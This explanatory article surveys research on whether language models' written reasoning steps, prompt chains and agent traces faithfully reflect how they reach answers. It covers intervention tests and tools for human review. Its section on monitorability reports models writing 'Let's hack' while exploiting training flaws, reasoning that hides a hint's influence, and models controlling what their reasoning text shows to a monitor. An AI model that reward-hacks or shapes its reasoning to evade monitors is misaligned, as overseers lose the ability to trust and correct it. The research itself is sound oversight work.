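# Explicit Reasoning Steps in Language Models: What They Let People Inspect and Where They Mislead

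## What it means to inspect a model through its written steps

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. It can answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. It computes each output by arithmetic on billions of numbers, which people cannot read directly. But many models also write intermediate text on the way to an answer, and people can read that. This text may be a few lines of working, the outputs of several named subtasks, or the log of an agent that has spent an hour repairing a program. Developers encourage it partly because it improves the answers. They also hope that readers can use it to see how the model reached its output and step in where something went wrong. How well this works depends on how accurately the text reflects the calculation.

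### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes each token from all the text so far, which is called its context. The software then adds the token to the end of that text, and the process repeats. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. The training data shaped the model earlier and is not part of the context. Because the context includes what the model has already written in a response, that text can affect what comes next.

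*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) gives a short formula for how a model generates text. If S₀ is the user's input and M is the model, then Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where ⊕ appends the new token to the sequence. Only the sequence passes from one cycle to the next. Software usually stores some internal results to save time, but the model could recompute them from the same tokens. Each cycle can do only a limited amount of calculation, so when a problem needs more, the model has to write intermediate results into the text.

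One analogy for a model that reasons in written steps is a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word between resets. This person would write down partial results to use after each reset, but would also do some of the calculation mentally and might use abbreviations that a visitor would misread. The person needs the whiteboard to solve the problem, but it doesn't show all of their reasoning.

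### Chains of thought, prompt chains and agent logs

A step is one written unit of intermediate work, such as a sentence of reasoning or a subquestion with its answer. Readers see steps in several forms, which record different things.

A chain of thought (CoT) is reasoning text that a model writes in one continuous pass before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) elicited this text by including eight worked examples in the prompt. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. When the prompt led the model to write its reasoning after the answer instead, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning, which is consistent with the text helping because it is in the context when the model answers. The paper described a chain of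 thought as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but noted that fully characterising the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

Current reasoning models need no worked examples because developers train them to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training shapes the reasoning text only indirectly, by rewarding the final answers that the text helps produce.

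In a prompt chain, a developer splits the task into named subtasks, gives each one to a separate model call, and feeds the output of one call into a later one. *AI Chains* (Wu, Terry and Cai, 2021) illustrates this with a chain that rewrites blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation. One call extracts the problems, such as too many words on the slides, another suggests improvements for each problem, and a last call combines the problems and suggestions into a friendly paragraph. A person can read and edit whatever passes between the calls, but the chain does not record how any single call turned its input into its output. Some developers also use an intermediate structure, which means they prescribe the format of a step and have the model fill in a rubric, a checklist or a database query before it decides.

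An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so its log covers actions as well as words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines an agent's trace similarly. Actions have effects outside the text, and a reviewer can compare the text with those effects. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end with a message that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

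Users often see less than the model wrote. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, documentation current in November 2026, no setting returns a Claude model's raw chain of thought. Users can get a summary written by a different model, and many recent models return no reasoning text unless the user requests that summary. OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens but does not show them through its API. Someone reading a summary is therefore one step further from the model's computation than a reader of the raw text, and findings about raw reasoning text may not apply to summaries.

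### One question, two dates and an answer

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) includes a small example. A model related to the early Claude 1.3 was asked, "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" It wrote two subquestions and answered that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004. It then chose "Yes".

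The researchers obtained these steps in two ways. In CoT decomposition, the model writes the subquestions and their answers in one pass, with the whole question in its context. In factored decomposition, each subquestion goes to a separate context, so the call that finds Paramore's date receives nothing about The Shins or any comparison. A final call then combines the answers. For this question, both methods produced the same subquestions and dates, so a reader who saw only those lines could not tell which method produced them.

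The reader can look up both founding dates, compare them, and see that they are enough to settle the question. If one date is wrong, the reader can correct it and see how that affects the conclusion. Someone who only wants to know whether "Yes" is the right answer can stop there, because the steps work as a proof regardless of who or what produced them.

Readers cannot tell from the text whether the model used those dates. It may have learned the comparison itself from its training data. It may tend to answer "Yes" to questions of this form, or the user may have hinted at the answer they expected. In each case, the model could have written the same two lines. Separate contexts do not remove the doubt, because the final call receives the original question along with the collected answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues concede that at that point the model can still ignore answers that do not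 fit its biases, although they expect the effect to be smaller than when the bias has already shaped the steps.

To test whether the model used the date, a researcher can change it from 1996 to 2010 and have the model answer again. If the answer changes from "Yes" to "No", the date was a load-bearing step, meaning the model used its content to reach the answer. If the answer stays "Yes", the model probably reached it some other way. Deliberately changing a step, or the internal activity behind it, is called an intervention, and researchers have developed a range of formal tests that use interventions.

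### Two paths from input to answer

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the situation as a small causal diagram with two paths. One runs from the prompt to the chain of thought and then to the answer, and the other runs straight from the prompt to the answer. On the first path, the question about the bands leads the model to write two dates, and the dates lead it to "Yes". In a bypass, the question produces "Yes" by the direct path alone, and the dates the model writes don't affect the answer. Both paths can operate at once, for instance when the model already favours an answer and the steps make it favour that answer more strongly. Jia and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a transcript whether the answer depends on the steps.

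On this view, a decomposition is transparent to the extent that the model reaches its answer through the written steps, regardless of how many there are or how neatly they are laid out. A reader can learn more about where an answer came from by reading two rough steps that the model relied on than twenty tidy ones that it bypassed.

The model can normally use the direct path from question to answer because the question stays in the context while it writes its answer. A developer can sometimes prevent this by leaving the question out of the final call. In the band example, that call could contain only the numbers 1996 and 2004 and the instruction to pick the smaller, but few real tasks can be reduced to so little information.

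How much a model can do through the direct path depends on its no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning. The band question is not hard. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model answered 77 per cent of a set of multi-step yes-or-no questions correctly with no reasoning text, against 87.3 per cent with a chain of thought. Even allowing for lucky guesses, it did not need the steps for many of those questions. But Korbak and colleagues argue that on problems that take a long series of dependent calculations, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, must use the written text as working memory, so some of the influence has to pass through it. They add that this does not guarantee that people can understand the text.

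Even when the answer depends on a written step, the steps may not show what led the model to write it. For example, a user might say that The Shins are surely the older band, and the model, which has no firm date for when they formed, might write an early one to fit. Changing that date in the steps would change the answer, which shows that the answer depends on it. But the date came from the user's remark, which the steps never mention. A reader would therefore want to know what influenced the steps, as well as whether the answer depends on them.

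### Correct, plausible, faithful and monitorable steps

The property the reader wants here is usually called faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper discusses explanations of language software in general and was written before chains of thought became common. Radhakrishnan and colleagues later adopted its definition for reasoning text. Written steps are faithful to the degree that they reflect what caused the model's output. Because an explanation is an approximation and loses information, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict yes-or-no standard. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given task or kind of input.

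Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that a reader's impression of the text measures only plausibility, because anyone who could judge faithfulness by looking would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case in that situation.

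Readers can separately check whether the steps are correct, meaning that they are true and the conclusion follows from them. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer and found that 48 were logically and mathematically correct, while the other two had reached the right answer by coincidence. A right answer therefore doesn't prove that the steps are right, and even the 48 correct chains don't establish how the model produced its answers.

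Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from the available evidence, such as its reasoning text. For example, an observer might try to detect whether a coding agent is cheating on its tests. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) assesses monitorability through legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning that the output required), and distinguishes its measure from faithfulness. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) adds the property of interest to the causal diagram as a separate element. A central quantity in its analysis is the information that the reasoning text and the output share once the prompt is known. If they share none, reading the text cannot help anyone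 understand the output.

These properties often occur together, so people confuse them, but each can hold alone. For example, a user might hint at "Yes" and the model might simply follow the hint, writing only the step "1996 mod 2004 = 1996". This step is correct and implies that 1996 is the smaller number, but most readers would find it baffling, it played no part in the answer, and it doesn't reveal the hint. A fluent sentence that dated The Shins to 1999 and invented a detail about their first rehearsal would be plausible but incorrect, and just as useless for tracing the answer or noticing the hint.

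Written steps can be faithful even when the rule they describe is false and convinces nobody. Suppose a model decides which of two bands is older by picking the one whose name comes later in the alphabet, and writes down exactly that. An observer could use the rule to predict the model's answers about other bands, but would learn nothing from it about whether the model gives in to hints.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that illustrates monitorability. It highlights the input words that supposedly mattered to its output, but it chooses random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlights don't show what influenced the output, and highlighted punctuation isn't a convincing explanation, yet a user can tell from the highlights when to distrust the output.

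This is why Korbak and colleagues recommend monitoring chains of thought while accepting that they represent the model's reasoning incompletely. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, and a monitor can flag the exploit from that line without a full account of the model's reasoning. Harmless-looking text supports a much weaker inference. It is poor evidence that nothing is wrong when the model could do the task without writing anything down, and even poorer when the model also has high CoT controllability, the ability to follow instructions about what its reasoning text may contain while it solves the task.

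## How a chain of named subtasks puts intermediate work in front of a reviewer

The argument for decomposition is that a reviewer can stop between the calls of a prompt chain, read the intermediate output and change it. A short list of problems is easier to check than a finished report, and when something is wrong, the reviewer can often find the call that caused it and fix it without redoing the rest.

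### The parts of AI Chains

Wu and colleagues worked out this design in detail in *AI Chains*. They reviewed 73 demonstrations of what language models could do and derived eight primitive operations, each narrow enough for one model call.

| Operation | What the call does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Assigns the input to a category | Judges that "What is the square root of banana?" has no answer |
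| Factual query | Supplies a fact | Gives the population of Washington state |
| Generation | Writes something new | Turns "breakfast" into a two-sentence horror story |
| Ideation | Lists ideas | Suggests fixes for slides with too much text |
| Information extraction | Pulls details out of a text | Finds the airport codes for a trip from Los Angeles to Miami |
| Rewriting | Puts a text into another form | Changes a first-person sentence into the third person |
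| Splitting points | Divides one text into a list | Separates feedback into individual problems |
| Composing points | Merges several items into one text | Combines problems and suggestions into a paragraph |

Each operation has a prompt template with blanks for its input and output, and a default temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is. The default is 0.7 for ideation and 0 for classification. Each operation also has a data type. Splitting produces a list, but ideation takes one item at a time, so the software sends each item to a separate call. Wu and colleagues call the named data that passes between operations data layers. A reviewer therefore sees a box labelled "Alex's presentation problems" with three entries, instead of the one long paragraph that a single call would have produced.

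The interface has two views. The Chain view is a flow chart of the whole task, with a preview of each data layer's contents. Clicking on an operation opens the Step view, which shows that operation's inputs and outputs and the full prompt that the model receives.

Users can edit a chain at three levels. Rewording the prompt for one step affects only that step. Editing an output, for instance by deleting a weak suggestion, also affects any other step that shares the data. Users can also add, remove or reconnect operations. Because these structural changes can overwrite a lot of work, users must first switch to an editing mode.

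### Tracing a fault through the peer-review chain

The peer-review chain rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation by someone called Alex. Its splitting call lists three problems: too much text on the slides, no clear structure, and no engagement with the audience. The ideation and composing calls use that list. When Wu and colleagues gave the whole task to a single call, it produced a mostly impersonal paragraph without concrete advice on all three problems. They note that a user would have no obvious way to change the prompt to get, say, more advice about crowded slides.

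If the chain's final paragraph offers Alex no advice on engaging the audience, the reviewer can start with the list of problems. If the list has only two entries, the splitting call missed one, and the reviewer can type it in. If all three problems are there but the third has no usable suggestions, the reviewer can rerun the ideation call for that problem or write a suggestion by hand. If the suggestions are fine, the composing call left them out, and its prompt needs work. In each case, the reviewer can keep the output of every step before the fault.

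The same connections let errors spread. If the first call misreads the problem, the mistake carries into every later call. Participants in the user study learned to catch such errors early. In one task, they made English and French flashcards for a trip to Paris, and the chain's first call proposed situations a traveller might face. Participants often deleted irrelevant topics, such as education, before the next call could write sentences about them.

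### What users gained and lost

Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people at a large software company, none of them a machine-learning expert. Each person did either the peer review or the flashcard task twice, once with the chain and once with a "Sandbox", a single text box where they could write any prompt, run it and edit the result. The order varied between participants. Both interfaces used the same 137-billion-parameter Google model, LaMDA, so a better model can't explain the differences between them.

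On seven-point scales, participants in Wu and colleagues' study rated the chain 5.4 for transparency and 6.2 for control, compared with 3.8 and 4.5 for the Sandbox. In the Sandbox, an average of 51 per cent of their runs repeated the previous one unchanged because they hoped for a better result. With the chain, the average was 36 per cent. When participants made edits, chain users mostly refined what the model had written, while Sandbox users more often discarded it. Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chained version 85 and 80 per cent of the time.

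One participant tried to rebuild the chain in the Sandbox by putting the problems and suggestions in one long prompt. The text became so tangled that the participant was "very nervous to edit anything" because they didn't know what else would change.

Nine participants found the chains more complex and harder to learn, and four lost track of how editing one entry would affect the final result. Three said they would choose the Sandbox for trying out ideas freely.

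The transparency score measures participants' impressions, recording how far they agreed that the system was open about how it reached its result. The raters' preferences measure quality. Neither shows whether the text of a step reflects how the model produced it. The researchers also designed the two chains for these tasks, so some of the improvement in quality may have come from giving the model a good plan, whether or not anyone inspected the intermediate text. LaMDA was weak at multi-step reasoning, and this kind of weakness was one of the original reasons for splitting tasks up. Now that models can carry out long tasks on their own, that reason has weakened much more than the case for inspection.

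### What the record between calls establishes

The software compiles the record of a prompt chain, so the record doesn't depend on the model describing its own work. If the log lists "too much text" as the ideation call's input and "use more graphics" as its output, those were the actual input and output. The log also shows what a call did not receive. Each ideation call in the peer-review chain gets only one problem, so the other two criticisms of Alex cannot have influenced that call's suggestions.

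Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) explain in *Iterated Decomposition* when a record of subtasks also shows what caused an answer, which a chain of thought cannot show by itself. If one model call writes the reasoning, and a second call has to use it because its other inputs aren't enough to solve the task directly, then the reasoning must have helped cause the answer.

A reviewer can learn more from the intermediate output when the second call receives nothing else. The composing call in the peer-review chain comes close to this condition, because its prompt contains the problems and suggestions but not the original feedback. Any true detail about Alex's presentation in the final paragraph must have come from those lists, apart from lucky guesses. The final call in the example of The Shins and Paramore doesn't meet the condition, because it also received the question.

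The record still doesn't show how each call did its work, so it doesn't prove that the composing call used every suggestion it received. A reviewer can test this by deleting a suggestion and running the call again.

### The argument for supervising process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, which developed the AI research assistant Elicit, based a general argument on this kind of inspection in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum, from those that developers optimise as a whole for good final results to those that break the task into steps people understand and supervise directly.

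Their first reason for preferring the second approach is that nobody can collect the final results of many important tasks. A forecaster predicting a policy's effects thirty years from now cannot wait to find out whether the method works. In the essay's smaller example, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements might search for studies, check whether each one had similar participants and an acceptable risk of bias, discard the studies that fail, and summarise the rest. Another reader can check each of these judgements even though the overall question has no answer key. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

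The second reason is that a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt a measure of outcomes than to do the job well, since any such measure is a stand-in for what people want. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that a system may avoid this problem if it is made of parts with understood roles, each built to fill its role well.

The name of a component can mislead a reviewer about what it does. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component called a dynamics network, which sounds like a model of how the game works. But training adjusted all the components together to win games, so the dynamics network need not represent anything a person would recognise. Similarly, if a developer tuned all the prompts in a chain jointly against a final score, a step labelled "risk of bias" might contain whatever text happened to raise that score.

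Ought's essay concedes that developers have a strong incentive to train a whole system on a single metric, because doing so can almost always improve that metric. It suggests that a process-based system could guard against this by having one part reject changes that would blur the role of another. One commenter was unconvinced and asked why the people maintaining a system would include such a safeguard when they were under pressure to improve its results. Another, on the forum LessWrong, thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome than to improve complicated modular processes.

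Both objections have force. Reppert and colleagues, who also worked at Ought, predicted that without better tools, training on outcomes would eventually far outperform supervision of process. Reasoning models, whose training mostly rewards final answers, have largely confirmed this. Even in a hand-built chain, each call usually goes to a model trained partly on outcomes. The chain's developer can still keep the division into steps, and the text that passes between them, free of the pressure that comes from training on outcomes.

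### Debugging a chain

Designing a chain brings its own problems, so Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *PromptChainer*, built a tool for people who write their own chains. Users could test one step by itself, run the whole chain while logging each output, or pause at a breakpoint and correct an output before the next call received it. Correcting an output at a breakpoint let them check the later steps without first fixing the earlier ones.

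Three designers and a developer at Google used the tool to build chains averaging 5.5 steps. One of them wanted a story to finish with "The End" and added the phrase to the outline, but the call that expanded outline points into paragraphs then repeated it over and over. Each prompt had looked fine separately, and the fault appeared only when they ran together. In the same story, a character named Morris hated eating flies at the start but seemed to like them by the end. Separate calls had written the paragraphs, so a reviewer who approved them one by one could have missed the contradiction.

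Reppert and colleagues made debugging into a routine. The developer starts with the simplest workable chain, runs it on examples with known answers, and scores the results. The developer then opens the failed cases in ICE, a viewer that records the inputs and outputs of every call, and finds the step that went wrong. The developer improves that step and runs the examples again.

One of their test tasks was to extract from reports of medical trials how well participants had stuck to the treatment. In the first version, a ranking model selected the most relevant paragraph and a language model answered from it. This was right 53 per cent of the time. In 51 of the 64 errors, the language model answered that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and each time the ranking model had selected a paragraph without the information. When the researchers supplied the correct paragraphs, accuracy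 rose to 77 per cent, so fixing selection could add up to 24 percentage points but would still leave 23 per cent of answers wrong. Better selection and worked examples for the answering step eventually brought the chain to 70 per cent.

In another task, the chain had to decide whether a trial used a placebo. The researchers added a branch that copied their own reasoning by identifying the groups in the trial and asking whether one of them looked like a placebo group. They added a second branch that asked about every paragraph and pooled the answers. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 per cent, but the traces showed that nearly all the improvement came from the second branch. The first, which looked more like expert reasoning, repeatedly classed the matter as unclear. A plain keyword search scored 94 per cent, so a language model was hardly needed for this question. It was needed for describing the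 placebo, where the keyword search scored 10 per cent and the chain 65, although on only 20 trials.

These developers always had the correct answers, so they knew an output was wrong before they looked for the cause. Someone reviewing a live workflow usually has to notice the error first.

### Review points in current workflows

Developers build many chains on automation platforms such as n8n, where users connect model calls to email, spreadsheets and other services in a visual editor. Tang, Zhou and Chen (*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, 2026) examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. They traced whether the model's output could reach an external action, such as sending a message or updating a database, and what steps came between. A human approval step was present in 167 workflows, or 2.78 per cent. In 26.52 per cent, the output could go straight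 to the action, and in 41.80 per cent it passed through program logic but no human approval step.

These workflows are public templates, many of them perhaps tutorials or demonstrations, and the researchers analysed their designs without watching them run. They also searched for explicit approval steps, so they probably missed workflows that save a reply as an email draft for a person to decide whether to send. Even so, the figures suggest that people who build chains seldom use the handovers for review.

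Tang and colleagues describe two workflows that put intermediate work in front of a reviewer. In the first, a model improves a submitted text and a person is asked to approve it through Slack or email. Approval publishes the text, rejection sends it to a separate path, and if nobody responds in time, the request goes to a manager. The second workflow processes invoices. A Claude model extracts the vendor and the amounts, then code repairs the formatting, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. A person sees only the ambiguous cases and marks them as paid, unpaid or for the archive. The automatic checks catch malformed and duplicate entries, but they do not fully compare the extracted amounts with the invoice. If the model misreads an amount and the entry otherwise looks normal, the error can go through unnoticed.

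Agents are harder to review because nobody lays out their steps in advance. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind AI Chains, presents Trace2Flow, a tool that turns the log of a finished agent run into a graph of connected steps. A reviewer can open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Reviewing after the run fits how people already work. The paper cites an earlier study in which developers did little live monitoring of coding agents and more often checked the work afterwards.

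Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether runs had succeeded. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions (65 per cent) when they had the graph, and in 7 of 23 (30 per cent) when they had only the chat and the output. Every run contained an error, so the experiment could not measure whether the graph also makes people reject successful runs.

The graph helped most when the error changed the structure of the process. In one task, a badly worded prompt had sent relevant articles to a spreadsheet and irrelevant ones to Slack, the reverse of what the user needed. Five of six people noticed the error with the graph, compared with one of six without it. The graph helped less when an agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as European, because the screening step was in the right position and only its content was wrong. Three of six people caught that error with the graph, compared with two of six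 without it.

Accuracy varied widely with how participants checked the agent's work. They judged it correctly in neither of the two sessions where they looked only at the graph, in one of the ten where they checked only the output, and in 17 of the 23 where they compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt. Participants chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may already have been better reviewers. One participant who got the CV task wrong had counted three CVs and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed that the agent had done the task correctly.

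A Trace2Flow graph is also weaker evidence than the log of a prompt chain, because a language model reconstructs the graph from the agent's log. The software limits the model to operations that match recorded tool calls and checks that the connections are valid, but the model still decides how the steps fit together. If something in the graph looks odd, or the result is especially important, a reviewer needs to check the agent's log.

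## Testing whether a written step drives the answer

One simple intervention is to change the founding date of The Shins and have the model answer again. Researchers have developed more systematic interventions, some of which alter the written steps and others the model's internal activity. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) points out that nobody has a record of a model's true reasoning to check a measure of faithfulness against, so the existing tests are only proxies.

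### Four changes to the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that later studies still use. Each starts from a chain of thought that the model has already written.

| Test | What the researcher does | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | The model still needed the missing part | The model had already settled on the answer, or the missing part only confirmed it |
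| Adding a mistake | Puts an error into one sentence and has the model continue from there | The model probably used that sentence | The model ignored the sentence, or noticed the error and corrected it |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model reword the start of the reasoning, then continues from there | The exact wording mattered, or the rewording altered the meaning | The exact wording did not matter |
| Filler | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The content of the reasoning mattered | The model did not need the content |

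*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* illustrates the four tests with the question of what 5! equals. The original steps expand 5! into 1×2×3×4×5 and multiply this out to get 120. If the researcher cuts the text after the expansion, the model answers 50. If the researcher changes the product to 100, the model answers 100. It still answers 120 when "times" replaces the multiplication signs, but it answers 100 when dots replace all the steps. A model would show this pattern if it relied on the meaning of its steps and not their wording.

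Lanham and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. In the early-answering test, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and recorded how often the model's answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

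The mistake test ranked the question sets in nearly the same order. In one AQuA problem, 30 per cent of an imaginary people own a television, and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures to get 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning but left the question unchanged, the model used the wrong figure and got 6 per cent. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67 per cent.

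A model's answers can depend heavily on its written reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves its accuracy. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only set where the model's answers depended more on the reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues measured how paraphrasing the reasoning or replacing it with filler affected accuracy. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a hidden code in the phrasing. Strings of dots as long as the longest chain of thought did not improve accuracy over answering directly, so the extra processing time did not explain the benefit of reasoning in that model. Later researchers often apply the filler test to single answers instead. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with just three dots, because earlier work had found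 repeated filler less reliable, and counts the chain as unfaithful if the answer stays the same.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often reasoning changed the answer. On seven of the eight question sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. On addition problems with between two and sixteen numbers, reasoning made less difference as the model got larger or the sum got easier. They described this as a decline in faithfulness, but the measure counts only changed answers. A model that gets a sum right with or without reasoning will score as unfaithful even if its written working matches its calculation. The result therefore shows that larger models needed the text less on these questions, but it does not show that their text was more misleading. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after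 the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful chain of thought, using P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer.

A chain C is sufficient if someone who reads only the chain can predict the answer A. This means that H(A | C), the uncertainty about A given C, is low. The chain is complete if, once the reader knows it, the prompt P doesn't help predict the answer any further. This means that I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that P and A share given C. The chain is necessary if the answer depends causally on it, so that changing C changes A.

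The line "1×2×3×4×5 = 120" is sufficient, because it contains the answer. It is not necessary if the model has memorised that 5! is 120 and would have given that answer whatever it wrote. If the model writes this line but answers 100 because the user was sure of that figure, the chain is incomplete. The truncation and mistake tests mainly measure necessity. To look for incompleteness, researchers more often plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

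Jia and colleagues also measure the conditions without writing a new test for each task. They block the model's access to the prompt or to the chain while it produces the answer, and measure how much the probabilities of the possible answers shift. A large shift when the chain is blocked should mean that the chain was necessary. They tried this on two models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B had acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3 per cent, so they expected a larger shift in Qwen3-8B, but its shift was smaller. The models ranked as expected on a second measure, the answer's sensitivity to small changes in each token. The researchers rely mainly on this measure, including when they train models to use their reasoning more.

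The failure is a reason for caution about necessity scores, though the score may not be its only cause. A chain can include an acknowledgement that the model followed a hint even when the model did not need that chain to reach its answer, so acknowledgement is an imperfect standard for judging necessity scores.

### Replacing a step inside the model

One drawback of editing the text is that the model may process the edited sentence differently from one it wrote itself. Activation patching lets researchers change what a step contributes while keeping its words the same.

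A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer takes as input. The model can use the activations of earlier tokens when it processes later ones, which is how a written step can affect what follows. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model once on a normal input and saves its activations, then runs it on an altered input that makes it fail. In the failing run, the researcher replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the right answer returns, that activation carried information the model needed.

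The two runs can also differ in whether the model writes out its reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) take activations from a run with written reasoning and put them into a run where the model answers directly. The operation h_direct(l, last) ← h_reasoning(l, i) replaces the last token's activation at layer l of the direct run with the activation of reasoning token i at the same layer. The remaining layers then process the substituted activation.

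Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used patching to test individual steps. They gave models lookup problems built from invented names, so that no answer could come from memory. Each prompt listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and the model had to follow two to six of these facts in sequence, writing down the name it reached at each step.

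Suppose the trail leads from Grunkum to Velit and from Velit to Sorra. In a second version of the prompt, the first hop leads to Dax instead. Both versions contain a fact that leads from Dax to Mirn. The researchers run the model on the second version and save its activations where it writes "Dax". Then they run the original and, where the model has written "Velit", overwrite the activations at one layer with the saved ones. The text still reads "Velit", so if the model now answers "Mirn", it must have taken the content of that step from the activations and used it for the next hop.

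This criterion is demanding because patching can disturb a model enough to produce a wrong answer, but a disturbed model would rarely produce the one name that the researchers had predicted. Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters, gave the predicted name in 76.9 per cent of 851 interventions at the eighth of its 36 layers. The rate was 11.3 per cent when the researchers put the same activations at a random place in the text, and zero when they patched after the model had given its answer. Patching had no effect from about the twentieth layer on, presumably because the model had already used the step's information from the earlier layers.

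To estimate the most their method could detect, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched the underlying fact in the prompt and had the model write all its steps again. The model then gave the predicted answer in 83 per cent of cases, so the 76.9 per cent for written steps is close to the maximum.

### How patching and text editing disagree

The researchers also ran the ordinary text test on the same problems. They replaced "Velit" with "Dax" in the written reasoning, cut everything after it and had the model continue. This gave the predicted answer 88.2 per cent of the time. The published totals imply roughly this breakdown of the 851 matched cases:

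| | Patching gave the predicted answer | Patching did not |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit gave the predicted answer | about 640 | 111 |
| Text edit did not | 14 | about 86 |

Only the cases where one method succeeded and the other failed affect the difference between their success rates. Text editing alone succeeded in 111 of the 851 cases and patching alone in 14, so text editing's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher. If neither method had an advantage, those 125 cases should have split about evenly. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a quadrillion (10^15) tries.

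Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how many steps the answer depends on, and they advise treating its scores as upper limits. An edit creates a visible inconsistency, and the model may reread the altered line and use it. The gap was 20.2 percentage points on two-hop problems and 6.6 on six-hop ones, so text editing overstated the number of such steps most on the easiest problems.

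But part of the gap may come from the patching. Patching facts that the model had to use gave a ceiling of 83 per cent, below the 88.2 per cent from text editing, so patching misses some real dependence. It changes only one layer, and the layers below still hold the original name. It also cuts the replacement short when the two names have different numbers of tokens. The true share of steps that drive the answer in these problems probably lies between the two results, both of which are well above half.

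In Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model from the same family, 54.8 per cent of steps were load-bearing by the patching test. The rate fell from 68.4 per cent on two-hop problems to 29.7 per cent on six-hop ones, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75 and 79 per cent throughout. Only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs were usable, compared with 224 for the larger one, because it was often wrong or misformatted its steps. Even in the runs where it wrote every step correctly and reached the right answer, its later text often did not depend on the steps in the expected way.

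### Task difficulty

Most other evidence suggests that models rely on their steps more as questions get harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this with a version of the mistake test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They counted the error as propagated if the final answer was wrong.

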